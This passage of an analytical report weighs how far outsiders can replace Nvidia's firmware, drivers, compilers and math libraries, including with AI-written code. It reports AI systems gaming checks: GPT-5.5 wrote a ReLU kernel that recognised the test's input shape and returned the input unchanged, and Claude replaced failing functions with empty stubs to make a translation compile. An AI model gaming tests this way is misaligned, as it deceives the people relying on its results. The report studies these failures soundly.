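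At first, operators could choose between the closed driver, which could run with or without the GSP, and the open driver, which required it. That choice is disappearing. In *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, Nvidia said the open driver had matched or exceeded the closed driver's performance and would become the default from release R560. Nvidia supports only the open driver on Blackwell and on Grace Hopper, which combines a Hopper GPU with Nvidia's own general-purpose processor. Customers with Maxwell, Pascal or Volta chips have to stay with the closed driver.

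An operator can now read and change the code that runs in the host's operating system, but can no longer avoid the GSP firmware by choosing a different kernel driver. This makes operators more dependent on the firmware, and Nvidia gives up little control by publishing the host code.

### Why open drivers still load Nvidia's firmware

The code Nvidia published began as a fork of its closed driver, and Airlie's slides describe it as unsuitable for inclusion in Linux itself. Nouveau's volunteer developers instead kept their own driver and added the ability to start Nvidia's GSP firmware and send it commands. The firmware added 62 MB to Linux's shared firmware collection. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes Nvidia's explanation that the main files come straight from its own driver package. Nouveau and Nvidia's driver therefore start the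 same program on the chip.

They also have to communicate with the GSP in the same way, which makes the dependence burdensome. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* explains how a command reaches the GSP. The driver puts a message in a queue. The message contains, in order, a header for the queue, a second header with the number of the function to call, and the data for that function. The GSP puts the result in another queue. The driver has to split any message longer than 16 pages of memory and mark the later parts as continuations.

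Nvidia defines the layout of these messages in files that accompany the firmware, and it changes them from release to release without promising that old drivers will still work. If a new release adds a four-byte field near the beginning of one message, everything after it moves by four bytes. A driver built for the old layout then sends the wrong values, even though the firmware's signature is still valid. Many of the functions are also undocumented, according to Corbet.

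Nouveau's developers responded by writing their first GSP support for the firmware from Nvidia's R535 release and planning to keep that version for as long as possible. Each new firmware version means more large files for Linux distributors to ship and more message layouts for developers to support. Airlie hoped to generate the code for these layouts automatically, and suggested that this would be easier if someone rewrote the driver in the programming language Rust. At the time, the driver could not yet handle faults properly or read the chip's sensors, and Airlie thought it needed more work before it could run computing jobs.

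Developers are now doing that with Nova, which Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* describes as the intended successor to Nouveau for all chips with a GSP. Nova is less of an outsiders' project than Nouveau was, because Nvidia's own engineers contribute to it. One of them proposed a set of changes in January, *gpu* (Tabi, 2026), that added basic start-up support for Turing chips and partial support for the GA100, the data-center chip of the Ampere generation. Tabi still treated the GA100 as experimental.

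Support for newer data-center chips came in pieces during the year:

- For Linux 7.2, developers added code that identifies Hopper and Blackwell chips and starts them through the FSP, as *NVIDIA's Nova Driver Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2* reports. The proposed changes for these chips went through at least twelve versions, according to a Phoronix item reposted by LinuxBot, in *NVIDIA Hopper & Blackwell GPU Support Moves Closer For Open-Source Nova Driver*. Nouveau could already run both generations by then.
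- For Linux 7.3 they improved GSP start-up and firmware handling, according to Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Nova Driver Gains Linux 7.3 Support*.
- In November, Maldonado (2026), in *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova*, reported that part of the code for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines would go into Linux 7.5, and that the rest would not arrive before 7.6.

Nova's support for data-center chips was still unfinished in late 2026, even though Nvidia was helping and firmware handled most of the difficult work. AI developers also could not simply replace the official driver with Nova, because CUDA's user-mode driver requires a kernel driver with the interface of its own release, and Nova's interface is different.

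An unofficial driver called nvdriver, released in late November or early December 2026, imitates Nvidia's interface. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nvdriver* (2026) reports that its developer used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help work out what the calls in Nvidia's driver do. Nvdriver runs at 95 to 123 percent of the official driver's speed on cards from the Maxwell generation to the latest GeForce models. It works with Nvidia's user-mode libraries, which the operator still needs. *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a 26 percent gain in memory bandwidth on the V100, an older data-center chip.

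Those figures are far better than Nouveau's during its lost decade, and they include cards like the GTX 1080, for which Nouveau never received the firmware it needed. But nvdriver replaces only the kernel driver. The chip checks the firmware's signature whichever driver the operator installs, so on any chip that requires signed firmware, nvdriver still needs Nvidia's firmware. Its developer has shown that an outsider can match Nvidia's kernel driver, but nobody has shown that an outsider can replace the firmware.

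### AMD

An operator that switched to AMD would still depend on signed firmware. AMD's recent GPUs also contain a security processor that authenticates firmware before the chip's other processors run it, and AMD does not publish its source code. Phoronix reported that AMD's firmware folder in Linux took up 80 MB and covered more than a decade of graphics chips as well as the Instinct chips AMD sells for AI, while Nvidia's 62 MB covered three generations.

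The two companies differ more in how they treat the driver, the layer above the firmware. AMD develops its main Linux kernel driver in the open, as part of Linux, and supplies the firmware that driver needs, including the firmware that controls clock speeds. Outsiders never had to write a rival driver without firmware it needed, as Nouveau's developers did for Nvidia's chips. They can change AMD's driver and keep a copy of its firmware, but if AMD put a location check in that firmware, they would be no more able to remove it than they would be with Nvidia's.

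## How well can outsiders replace the drivers, compilers and libraries?

An Nvidia chip checks the signature on its firmware, but it will run any GPU program and accept correctly formatted commands from any driver. Outsiders can therefore try to replace all the software above the firmware. They have done best with the math routines, where open code now matches or beats Nvidia's on some workloads. Their user-mode drivers are much less complete, and most of the fast open code still reaches the chip through Nvidia's assembler and user-mode driver.

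### User-mode drivers

LibreCUDA, an open-source project, does the basic work of a user-mode driver without CUDA's driver library. It sends requests directly to Nvidia's published kernel driver, loads a precompiled GPU program, and writes the launch command into a queue that the chip reads. The example in its documentation runs `write_float`, which changes one number in the chip's memory from 0 to 3.1415.

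LibreCUDA's developers say it offers only rudimentary functions and is not ready for production use. PyTorch and Nvidia's libraries need far more from CUDA than those functions. Even a finished version would need Nvidia's kernel driver below it, Nvidia's firmware below that, and a compiler to produce the programs it loads.

Tiny Corp, a small company founded by the programmer George Hotz, avoided having to imitate all of CUDA by writing its own framework, tinygrad. The framework does a similar job to PyTorch, and its driver has to support only the functions tinygrad uses. In *Five years of tinygrad* (geohot, 2025), Hotz wrote that the company had six people and that tinygrad had 18,935 lines of code, excluding tests. The drawback is that software written for CUDA does not run on tinygrad.

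According to tinygrad's *Runtimes*, users can run an Nvidia chip through CUDA or through tinygrad's own runtime, NV, which supports the Ampere and Ada generations. On Linux, NV can send its requests to Nvidia's kernel driver, much as LibreCUDA does. *Adventures with TinyGrad* uses tinygrad's definitions of those requests but compiles its test program with Nvidia's NVCC.

Tiny Corp had to replace more on Apple's computers, because macOS has had no Nvidia driver since 2018. Its TinyGPU software lets a Mac use an Nvidia card in an external box connected by USB4 or Thunderbolt. PC Gamer's *Apple rubberstamps an open source driver to allow Nvidia GPUs to run* reports that Apple approved the driver in 2026 and that Tiny Corp announced the approval on April 1. On a Mac, Tiny Corp's code serves as both the kernel driver and the user-mode driver.

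TinyGPU still uses Nvidia's firmware and compiler. According to Tom's Hardware's *Apple MacBook successfully runs an Nvidia GPU through USB4*, the driver works only on chips with a GSP, which needs Nvidia's signed firmware on any computer, including a Mac. The setup instructions in tinygrad's *TinyGPU* install Nvidia's compiler inside a program that lets a Mac run Linux software. In October 2025, Tiny Corp offered an open compiler, NAK, as an alternative.

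TinyGPU works, but it was very slow in an early test. The YouTuber Alex Ziskind used it to run Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on an RTX 5090, then Nvidia's top consumer card. TechSpot reports a speed of 7.48 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. Generating each token requires reading nearly all the model's weights from memory, so memory speed is usually the limit. The card's memory can supply 1,800 gigabytes per second, but TinyGPU was getting 33, less than 2 percent. That works out to about 4.4 gigabytes per token, roughly the size of such a model at four bits per parameter, so full memory speed would have allowed about 400 tokens per second.

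Ziskind blamed inefficient GPU programs, not the cable. The Mac's own graphics processor was about ten times as fast when it ran llama.cpp, a popular open program for language models. PC Gamer, describing the same video, says the Nvidia cards beat the Mac's processor, perhaps because it compared them with tinygrad running on the Mac. But the card started its answers three to four times sooner than the Mac. Processing a prompt involves more matrix multiplication than writing the answer does, so memory speed matters less.

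scottjg (2026), a programmer who set out to play games on a Mac with an external Nvidia card, found TinyGPU little use for other purposes. It works only with tinygrad, which supports few AI models. So a small team can replace Nvidia's software on the host computer for a narrow purpose, but making the replacement fast and broadly useful takes much longer. Hotz, after five years of work, thought there were "probably 5 more years to go".

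### Compilers that still need Nvidia's assembler

Most open compilers for Nvidia chips stop at PTX. Nvidia's ptxas assembler or the compiler inside its driver then has to turn the PTX into machine code.

Triton is the most widely used of them. Its users write GPU programs in a form of Python that describes operations on blocks of a matrix, and Triton divides those operations among threads and manages the movement of data. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) describes it as an integral part of PyTorch's compiler and says that many language-model systems use it. Programmers often have to tune a Triton program by hand for a particular workload, and the program's speed varies between chips. On Nvidia chips, Triton produces PTX.

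TileLang also lets programmers work with blocks, but gives them finer control over how data is arranged in memory and when it moves. It produces CUDA C++ source code, so it depends on NVCC as well as the assembler.

MAX, a system made by the American start-up Modular, runs AI models without Nvidia's math libraries. A user called Gonsolo asked on Modular's forum whether MAX could run on Nouveau, the volunteer-written kernel driver. Another participant replied that this would be very difficult, because MAX still uses the part of CUDA that communicates with the chip. MAX works with Nvidia's open kernel driver but also needs the closed user-mode driver. It is unclear from the discussion whether MAX gives that driver PTX or finished machine code, but either way, an operator without the driver cannot use MAX on an Nvidia chip.

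A compiler that uses no one else's code can still depend on ptxas. Zaneham's *Booth* presents an open compiler that accepts CUDA or Triton programs and can be built with just an ordinary C compiler. It produces machine code for AMD's chips, but only PTX for Nvidia's. Programs written by AI often have the same dependence. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) found PTX instructions in the source code of 94 percent of its programs for the B200.

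A saved copy of ptxas keeps working, so the difficulty of replacing it matters only when the operator gets chips from a generation the copy does not support.

### Replacing the assembler

A PTX program can use as many registers (small, fast storage slots) as its programmer likes. An assembler for a real chip has to fit the program into a limited number of registers, choose actual instructions and arrange them so that the chip wastes little time. In *PTXAS v13.0*, grigoryevko analyzed Nvidia's finished assembler, aiming to document it well enough for someone else to write a replacement. grigoryevko gives the size of this large program as 37.7 megabytes and found no code in it from LLVM, the open compiler project that many companies build on.

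The timing of instructions is especially easy to get wrong. The open-source project basalt, written for Nvidia's consumer Blackwell cards, explains why. Each instruction is 128 bits long, and 21 of those bits control its timing, including how many cycles the chip waits before the next instruction. The chip does not check whether the wait is long enough. A simple addition takes four cycles on the card that basalt's developer tested. If the code sets a wait of two cycles and the next instruction uses the result, that instruction reads the register's old value. The program runs at full speed, reports no error and produces a wrong number. In AI training, the only sign might be a model that learns slightly less well.

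basalt's developer worked out the timing rules by measuring one RTX 5070 Ti and studying ptxas's output. To test them, the developer removed Nvidia's timing from a collection of programs, calculated new timing, and ran the old and new versions on the card. All 439 programs that could be compared gave identical results. The new timing used 1.05 times as many cycles for issuing instructions. basalt's assembler also reproduced 87.5 percent of 5.2 million instructions from Nvidia's own libraries exactly, refused the rest, and got none wrong.

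These results are impressive, but basalt does only the last part of ptxas's job. It starts with a text version of the machine code, so something else has to choose the instructions and registers. It does not support the data-center Blackwell chips (B100, B200 and GB200) because they encode instructions differently. The developer also used ptxas as the standard of correctness throughout. Anyone supporting a new generation without Nvidia's assembler for it would have to discover the equivalent rules without known correct output to compare against.

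### NAK, an open compiler that produces machine code

NAK, the compiler that Tiny Corp offers as an option, compiles to machine code without ptxas. It is part of Mesa, the main collection of open-source graphics drivers for Linux. Phoronix's *Rust-Written NAK Compiler Merged For Nouveau/NVK In Mesa 24.0* reports that Faith Ekstrand led about half a year of work on it before Mesa adopted it. NAK became the default compiler for Turing and later chips in NVK, Mesa's user-mode driver for Nvidia hardware.

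A computer can run NVK on top of Nouveau, with Nvidia's firmware as the only closed Nvidia software. This combination depends less on Nvidia's software than Triton, TileLang or MAX do. But NVK accepts programs written for Vulkan, an industry standard for graphics and computing, and cannot run CUDA programs or use cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL. Nouveau and NVK can already run a language model through llama.cpp, which supports Vulkan.

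NVK was slow at first. In *ramalama/mesa*, Airlie (2025) compared it with Nvidia's own software by running the language model Qwen3-8B with llama.cpp on an RTX 5080 and an RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card. He concluded that NVK was "starting from a fair way behind". Mesa had only just added basic support for the chips' matrix units, the circuits that do most of an AI model's arithmetic, and the compiler still needed a lot of optimization.

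NVK's developers improved it quickly. Two months later Herbst (2025), in *Cooperative Matrix in NVK*, reported on a small benchmark of those matrix units. NVK had started at 20 percent of the speed of Nvidia's driver, had reached up to 70 percent in the main version of Mesa, and had reached up to 92 percent in a development version. Herbst, who works at Red Hat, listed the changes responsible:

- NVK had set aside memory in a way that let the chip run only one group of threads where two would fit. Fixing this doubled the benchmark's speed.
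- When one group of threads had to wait for its memory operations to finish, NVK made the wait apply across the whole chip. Limiting it to that group added 50 percent.
- Using the chip's built-in address arithmetic, instead of separate instructions, added another 5 percent.

If the three gains multiply, they make the benchmark 3.15 times as fast, raising it from 20 to 63 percent of Nvidia's speed. None of them required secret information from Nvidia, and Herbst found Nvidia's public CUDA documentation "pretty helpful". However, a benchmark that only multiplies small matrices is much easier than a whole training program, and the 92 percent figure came from unfinished code.

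NVK also lags behind new hardware. Mesa warns that support for a new generation of chips may take up to a year after launch, because Nouveau's developers need time to get the hardware and documentation from Nvidia. An AI company that wants to use the newest chips at launch could not accept that delay, but it would matter less to an operator with smuggled chips that are already two years old.

### Matrix multiplication against cuBLAS

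An operator who keeps Nvidia's compiler and driver may not need its math libraries. Yadav, Zhao and Kumar compared a 53-line Triton program with Nvidia's cuBLAS library on three chips in *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They multiplied square matrices of 16-bit numbers, let Triton choose the fastest of 18 settings, and averaged 50 runs. The table gives Triton's speed as a percentage of cuBLAS's, calculated from their measurements.

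| Matrix size | H100 NVL | B200 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| 8,192 × 8,192 | 76% | 62% | 101% |
| 12,288 × 12,288 | 86% | 64% | 100% |
| 16,384 × 16,384 | 87% | 67% | 100% |

Triton is as fast as Nvidia's cuBLAS library on most matrix sizes on the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation version of Blackwell, but about a third slower on the B200, the data-center version. On matrices shaped like those in the language model LLaMA-7B, Triton reached 59 to 66 percent of cuBLAS's speed on the B200 and 91 to 98 percent on the H100. Nvidia redesigned the B200's matrix units, and programs have to manage them in a new way to get full speed.

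The same study tested CuTile, Nvidia's own tool for writing GPU programs in Python. On the B200, CuTile reached 52 to 63 percent of cuBLAS's speed, slower than Triton. Nvidia's engineers presumably know the chip better than anyone, so much of Triton's shortfall probably comes from using short, general programs, whereas cuBLAS has routines Nvidia tuned for each chip. Outsiders can write specialized routines too, given enough time.

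*TileLang* (2025) reports better results. TileLang programs ran at 1.10 times the speed of Nvidia's cuBLAS library on the RTX 4090, 0.97 times on the A100 and 1.00 times on the H100. These are the developers' own figures and do not include the B200. Even so, outsiders seem able to match cuBLAS on a chip that has been out for a couple of years.

Suppose matrix multiplication takes up 60 percent of a training step with cuBLAS, and the replacement runs at 65 percent of cuBLAS's speed. The step then takes $0.4 + 0.6/0.65 \approx 1.32$ times as long. An operator with a cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 3,200 more to finish on the same date. Those would cost a lot of money, but the slowdown would hardly stop an operator who already has the 10,000. Triton on the B200 was also twice as fast as cuBLAS on the H100 for matrices of 8,192 rows, so the B200 was still worth having without Nvidia's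 library.

### Attention against cuDNN

Outsiders have done even better with attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token to the others. For each pair of tokens $i$ and $j$, the model calculates a score $S_{ij}$ and turns the scores into weights:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}}}$$

Large scores can make the exponentials overflow, so programs subtract a number $m_i$ from every score in the row. This does not change the answer, because the factor $e^{-m_i}$ cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. A fast attention program reads the scores in blocks and usually sets $m_i$ to the largest score seen so far. When a later block contains a larger score, the program may have to rescale everything it has added up, and the matrix units may have to wait.

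In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) removed that delay in one common case by fixing $m_i$ in advance. They also replaced the chip's built-in exponential function with a faster but less accurate approximation. Stashuk and Yu work at Meta, and Shah works at Colfax Research. The three wrote the program in TLX, which *TileBench* (2026) describes as an extension of Triton.

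On a B200, their program was 7.3 percent faster on average than FlashAttention-4, the leading open attention program for Blackwell. In the forward pass, where the model calculates its output, it was about 13 percent faster when every token could attend to every other, but 1.5 percent slower when tokens could attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models. In another set of tests against several rival programs, including cuDNN, the average gains were 13.4 percent in the forward pass and 24.4 percent in the backward pass, where training calculates its corrections.

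Some of that speed came from giving up accuracy. The largest relative error in one of the gradients, the numbers used to correct the model during training, was about 1.5 percent, compared with 0.24 percent for FlashAttention-4. Both errors were within the limits that Stashuk and colleagues had set, but they tested random inputs, so the effect on a real training run is uncertain. Certain extreme scores would also produce invalid results, so an operator would need a slower program to handle them.

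Figures for cuDNN vary widely between studies, so comparisons with it need some care. For longer texts, Yadav and colleagues measured cuDNN's attention at about half the speed of FlashAttention-2, an older open program, on the H100 and about 40 percent on their other two chips. These results seem too low to be cuDNN's best performance, and may reflect how PyTorch called it in their tests.

The TLX result is still good evidence that Nvidia has no lasting monopoly on fast attention programs. FlashAttention-4 also came from outside Nvidia, though its developers wrote it in Nvidia's CuTe DSL language. On the older H100, TileLang's developers report reaching 98 percent of the speed of FlashMLA, a hand-optimized attention program from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, with about 70 lines of Python. But all of these programs use Nvidia's assembler. Stashuk and colleagues also relied on Nvidia's published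 PTX documentation to use the new instructions that made their program fast.

### From one chip to a cluster

Nvidia publishes the source code of NCCL, the library that the chips in a cluster use to combine their results, so nobody has to rebuild it from scratch. But NCCL's GPU programs use CUDA, and the library calls CUDA to reserve memory and launch them. An operator who replaced CUDA with NVK or tinygrad's runtime would have to rewrite NCCL for the new driver. Microsoft publishes an alternative, MSCCL++, but on Nvidia chips it also runs on CUDA.

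The software for the high-speed links between chips is harder to replace. LibreCUDA, TinyGPU and NVK are projects for operating a GPU, but none of them replaces Fabric Manager, Nvidia's closed program for managing the switches that connect the chips.

A programmer could presumably avoid Nvidia's special links and send data through PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. Suppose eight H100s are training a model with 8 billion parameters and each has calculated 16 gigabytes of corrections. A common method arranges the chips in a ring, and each sends $2 \times \tfrac{7}{8} \times 16 = 28$ gigabytes to its neighbor. This takes about 0.06 seconds over Nvidia's links, through which an H100 can send about 450 gigabytes per second. It takes at least 0.44 seconds over PCIe, which carries no more than about 64 gigabytes per second. The operator could avoid part of the delay by sending some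 corrections while the chips calculate others. But large models often need the chips to exchange data many times within a training step, and the slower connection then causes a longer delay.

Outsiders also have less chance to practice on this equipment. basalt's developer needed only one consumer card, and Ziskind tested TinyGPU on cards that anyone can buy. A server with eight data-center GPUs costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some faults appear only when thousands of chips run together. Much of the volunteer work on drivers and assemblers is therefore for consumer cards, while export rules mainly target data-center chips.

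LibreCUDA's example, Ziskind's TinyGPU tests and Airlie's NVK tests each used one GPU at a time, and Ziskind and Airlie were running models that others had trained. None was a large training run without Nvidia's user-mode software. Hotz treats a fully independent stack for training the best models as a goal not yet reached. Tiny Corp is working first on removing the last outside dependencies from its software for AMD's chips, not Nvidia's.

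For most operators, an old copy of CUDA would be a better way to avoid the rule than any of these replacements, because it is complete, runs fast on the chips it supports, and includes working software for clusters. Open replacements become important if Nvidia ships a new chip whose only compatible CUDA release contains the rule. If the check were in cuBLAS or cuDNN, the operator could replace those libraries fairly easily. If it were in the user-mode driver or the assembler, the operator would have to finish work that LibreCUDA and basalt have only begun, and do it for a data-center chip.

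The table shows the best open replacement for each layer. The kernel-driver entry uses the results for nvdriver, the unofficial driver released in late 2026.

| Layer | Best open replacement | Speed | What it still needs from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | Nvidia's own published driver, or nvdriver | nvdriver: 95 to 123% of the official driver on the cards tested | Signed firmware |
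| User-mode driver for CUDA programs | LibreCUDA, at an early stage | No benchmark | Kernel driver, signed firmware and usually a compiler |
| User-mode driver for tinygrad | tinygrad's NV runtime, or TinyGPU on a Mac | TinyGPU: under 2% of an RTX 5090's memory speed in an early test | Signed firmware and usually NVCC; on Linux, NV can also use Nvidia's kernel driver |
| User-mode driver and compiler for Vulkan programs | NVK with NAK | Up to 70% of Nvidia's driver in a matrix benchmark; up to 92% in a development version | Signed firmware, and documentation for new chips |
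| Compiler for AI programs | Triton or TileLang | Depends on the program | Assembler and user-mode driver; TileLang also needs NVCC |
| Assembler | basalt, for the last step only and only on consumer Blackwell cards | 1.05 times the cycles for issuing instructions | ptxas, as a reference and for the earlier steps |
| Matrix multiplication (cuBLAS) | TileLang on the H100; Triton on the B200 | 100% on the H100; 62 to 70% on the B200 for square matrices | Compiler or assembler, and user-mode driver |
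| Attention (cuDNN) | The TLX program by Stashuk and colleagues | Average gains of 13.4% (forward pass) and 24.4% (backward pass) in B200 tests that included cuDNN | Assembler and user-mode driver |
| Communication (NCCL) | NCCL itself, from its public source | Same as Nvidia's version | NVCC and user-mode driver |
| Link control (Fabric Manager) | None among these projects; PCIe could carry the data instead | PCIe has about a seventh of the H100 links' speed | Fabric Manager, for the fast links |

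## What does a replacement cost now that AI writes much of the code?

Much of the work that LibreCUDA, basalt and similar projects have left unfinished is programming, and AI has made programming much cheaper. In 2026 engineers used AI to rewrite programs of more than half a million lines in weeks or months, at perhaps a tenth of the former cost. A driver is harder to rewrite than those programs, because outsiders have neither its source code nor good tests for it. But if AI cuts the cost of a driver by a similar factor, an operator with 10,000 chips would probably lose more money because the replacement runs slower than it would spend on writing the replacement.

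### AI-written GPU programs

Researchers often measure how well AI writes GPU programs with a set of 250 tasks that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, published in February 2025. Each task gives an AI model some PyTorch code, and the model has to write a GPU program that produces the same results faster. The main score over $N$ tasks is

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{\text{number of correct programs more than } p \text{ times as fast as PyTorch}}{N}$$

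so fast₁ is the share of tasks on which the model's program is correct and beats PyTorch. Early scores were low. According to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026), the best models of the time matched PyTorch on fewer than 20 percent of tasks. On single operations, DeepSeek-R1 scored 12 percent with its first attempts and the other models 3 to 10 percent. Feedback helped a lot: when DeepSeek-R1 could revise its programs over ten rounds, its score on short sequences of operations rose from 36 to 72 percent.

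Three months later, Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (2025), in *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)*, described AI-written programs that beat PyTorch without using any library. On an L40S, one of Nvidia's data-center chips, their program for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices ran at 101 percent of PyTorch's speed. Another, for layer normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through a network, ran at 484 percent. The comparison favored the AI's programs because PyTorch used full 32-bit arithmetic, while the test's tolerance of 0.01 allowed them to use faster, less precise arithmetic.

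In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much flaws like this matter. They gave the KernelBench tasks to seven leading models in May 2026, kept the fastest correct program out of five attempts, and timed the programs on an H200. By the usual method, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote programs that averaged 1.43 times the speed of PyTorch's.

Zhang and colleagues then made the test fairer in two ways. First, they turned on TF32 for PyTorch, which takes one line of code. Nvidia chips since the Ampere generation can speed up 32-bit matrix multiplication by rounding the numbers to this shorter format, so an AI's program could otherwise appear much faster just by using TF32 and calling cuBLAS. Second, they checked each program on hidden inputs, which were the original numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 to 0.88,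 and no model beat PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty.

The negative inputs exposed a cheat in GPT-5.5's program for ReLU, a very common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the numbers in the standard test were positive, so the correct output was identical to the input. The program checked whether its input had the shape used in that test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The standard test counted this as correct and 374 times as fast as PyTorch. A review of the 453 programs that still appeared to beat PyTorch after the hidden tests found four more cheats.

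A few results like that can inflate an average. If one program out of ten is 374 times as fast as PyTorch and the other nine match it, the ordinary average speed-up is 38.3, while the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten speed-ups multiplied together, is 1.8. Zhang and colleagues used the geometric mean, but many developers report the ordinary one. In a comparison of AI systems in *LLM4LLM* (2026), KernelBlaster has an ordinary average of 10.2 and a geometric mean of 2.6 on the same tasks.

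The 0.88 figure probably underestimates what AI can do, because the models could not test and revise their programs. With 16-bit numbers, which are more common in training, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on sequences of operations, because it combined several operations into one program and so accessed memory less often. GPT-5.5 also wrote a correct program for 98 percent of the tasks, so its main difficulty was speed. But the models could call Nvidia's cuBLAS library, so these scores are a poor guide to how they would do without it.

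AI systems that can test and revise do much better. *CompoundingKernel* describes a system that ran more than a thousand AI agents at once on 235 tasks for the B200. Each agent started from an earlier program or a new design, and checks outside the AI tested whether its program was correct. The benchmark's website confirmed a correct program for every task. On the 209 tasks with public leaderboards, the programs were 4.4 times as fast as the benchmark's reference versions, and by November 2026 the system ranked first on three leaderboards. The reference versions are not cuBLAS, so the result doesn't show whether AI can match Nvidia's best routines on the B200, where Triton is still about a third slower than those routines. The number of reliable speed measurements limited the search more than the number of agents did. An operator with thousands of chips could take many more of these measurements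 than a university laboratory.

AI has also moved whole models to a different vendor's chips. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model got prompt processing, one part of running a language model, to work on AMD's MI355X in about three days. Anthropic said this usually takes up to 12 months and that the AI wrote almost all the GPU programs. In July the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, had used Claude over a weekend to get the company's software for running models working on AMD hardware. SemiAnalysis thinks AMD's open compiler and GPU programs make its chips easier for AI agents to work with. Both ports were for running existing models, not for training, and Anthropic could presumably rely on AMD's own driver and firmware.

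### Two very large rewrites

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He used up to 64 copies of Claude at once (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two more looked for mistakes without seeing the translator's reasoning, and another corrected them. The first full translation did not work at all, and at one stage it had about 16,000 compiler errors. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones, so he had to change the instructions. He merged the new version once it passed all of Bun's existing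 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks on Linux.

The AI use cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. At $500,000 a year each, they would have cost $1.5 million, about eight times the combined cost of the AI and 11 days of Sumner's time. Sumner has an interest in the result, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. But the new version works well enough that Anthropic has shipped it in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June.

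GitHub's project was larger but less rushed. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes rewriting the program that runs GitHub's AI coding assistant in more than 800,000 lines of Rust, and says a rewrite of that size was not affordable before AI agents. According to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, the work took about three and a half months, during which GitHub shipped 135 releases. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000, and the project took three weeks of Toub's time. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that this leaves out the time of Toub's colleagues, who reviewed the changes and wrote the code that connects the new program to other software. No human read all 800,000 lines, but InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime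 to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 separate batches of changes, which GitHub checked with automated tests and human review.

OpenAI had a similar experience with a new product. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, estimates that the team, whose AI wrote every line of code, took about a tenth of the time it would have needed by hand. A tenfold saving therefore seems a reasonable guess for software that suits AI well.

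Bun was unusually well suited to an AI-assisted rewrite. Its tests were in TypeScript and did not depend on the language Bun itself used, so Sumner could run them on both the old and new versions. In a July post about the rewrite, the programmer Simon Willison said he thinks this was crucial (Willison (2026)). Cloudflare had a similar experience when one engineer spent about $1,100 on AI to reproduce most of Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, in a week. sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* quotes the company as saying that four conditions made this possible, the first being a well-specified target, and that the method works much less well if any one of them is missing.

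### Why a driver is harder

Sumner's copies of Claude could read every line of the program they were replacing. But an operator who wants to replace Nvidia's user-mode driver or its assembler has only the chip, some documentation and Nvidia's machine code. The operator could still run both versions and compare the results, as basalt's developer did with ptxas. That works well for cases the operator thinks to try, but Engineer's Codex warns that AI agents tend to miss the hidden behavior of an old system, even when its source code is available.

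Nvidia's tests for its closed driver and libraries are not public, so the operator would also have to write its own. Checking a matrix multiplication is easy, but it is much harder to check that the driver recovers properly when a chip fails in the middle of a job, or that two programs sharing a chip never corrupt each other's memory. An AI that returns its input unchanged to pass a ReLU test might find similar shortcuts in a driver, and if the tests were weak, nobody would notice until a training run went wrong.

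Some faults also appear only at large scale. Sumner found 19 cases where the new version of Bun did worse than the old one. In one, a placeholder that Claude had left in the code lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. All the tests passed, and the fault appeared only when people used Bun on very large projects. A similar mistake in the software that links GPUs might do no harm with 64 chips but stop a training run on 10,000. To find it, the operator would need to stop useful work on the whole cluster. If 10,000 chips cost $300 million and last four years, each day of testing on all of them uses up about $205,000 of their value.

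AI has helped with some GPU drivers, including nvdriver, whose developer used Claude. TweakTown's *You may hate the idea of AI coding* reports that developers are using GitHub Copilot to maintain Linux drivers for AMD cards from the Radeon HD 6000 series and earlier. Some people doubt this will last, because the changes need careful checking and the AI costs money. Both projects had public driver code to build on.

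Work on replacing the closed layers is at an earlier stage. *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) presents tools for producing machine code for Nvidia's GB10, the chip in its DGX Spark desktop computer, without copying Nvidia's code. The part of a compiler that produces optimized code for a particular chip is expensive to build and maintain, and Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a Compiler*, are investigating whether a language model can do the same work. Neither project provides a user-mode driver that could run PyTorch on a cluster.

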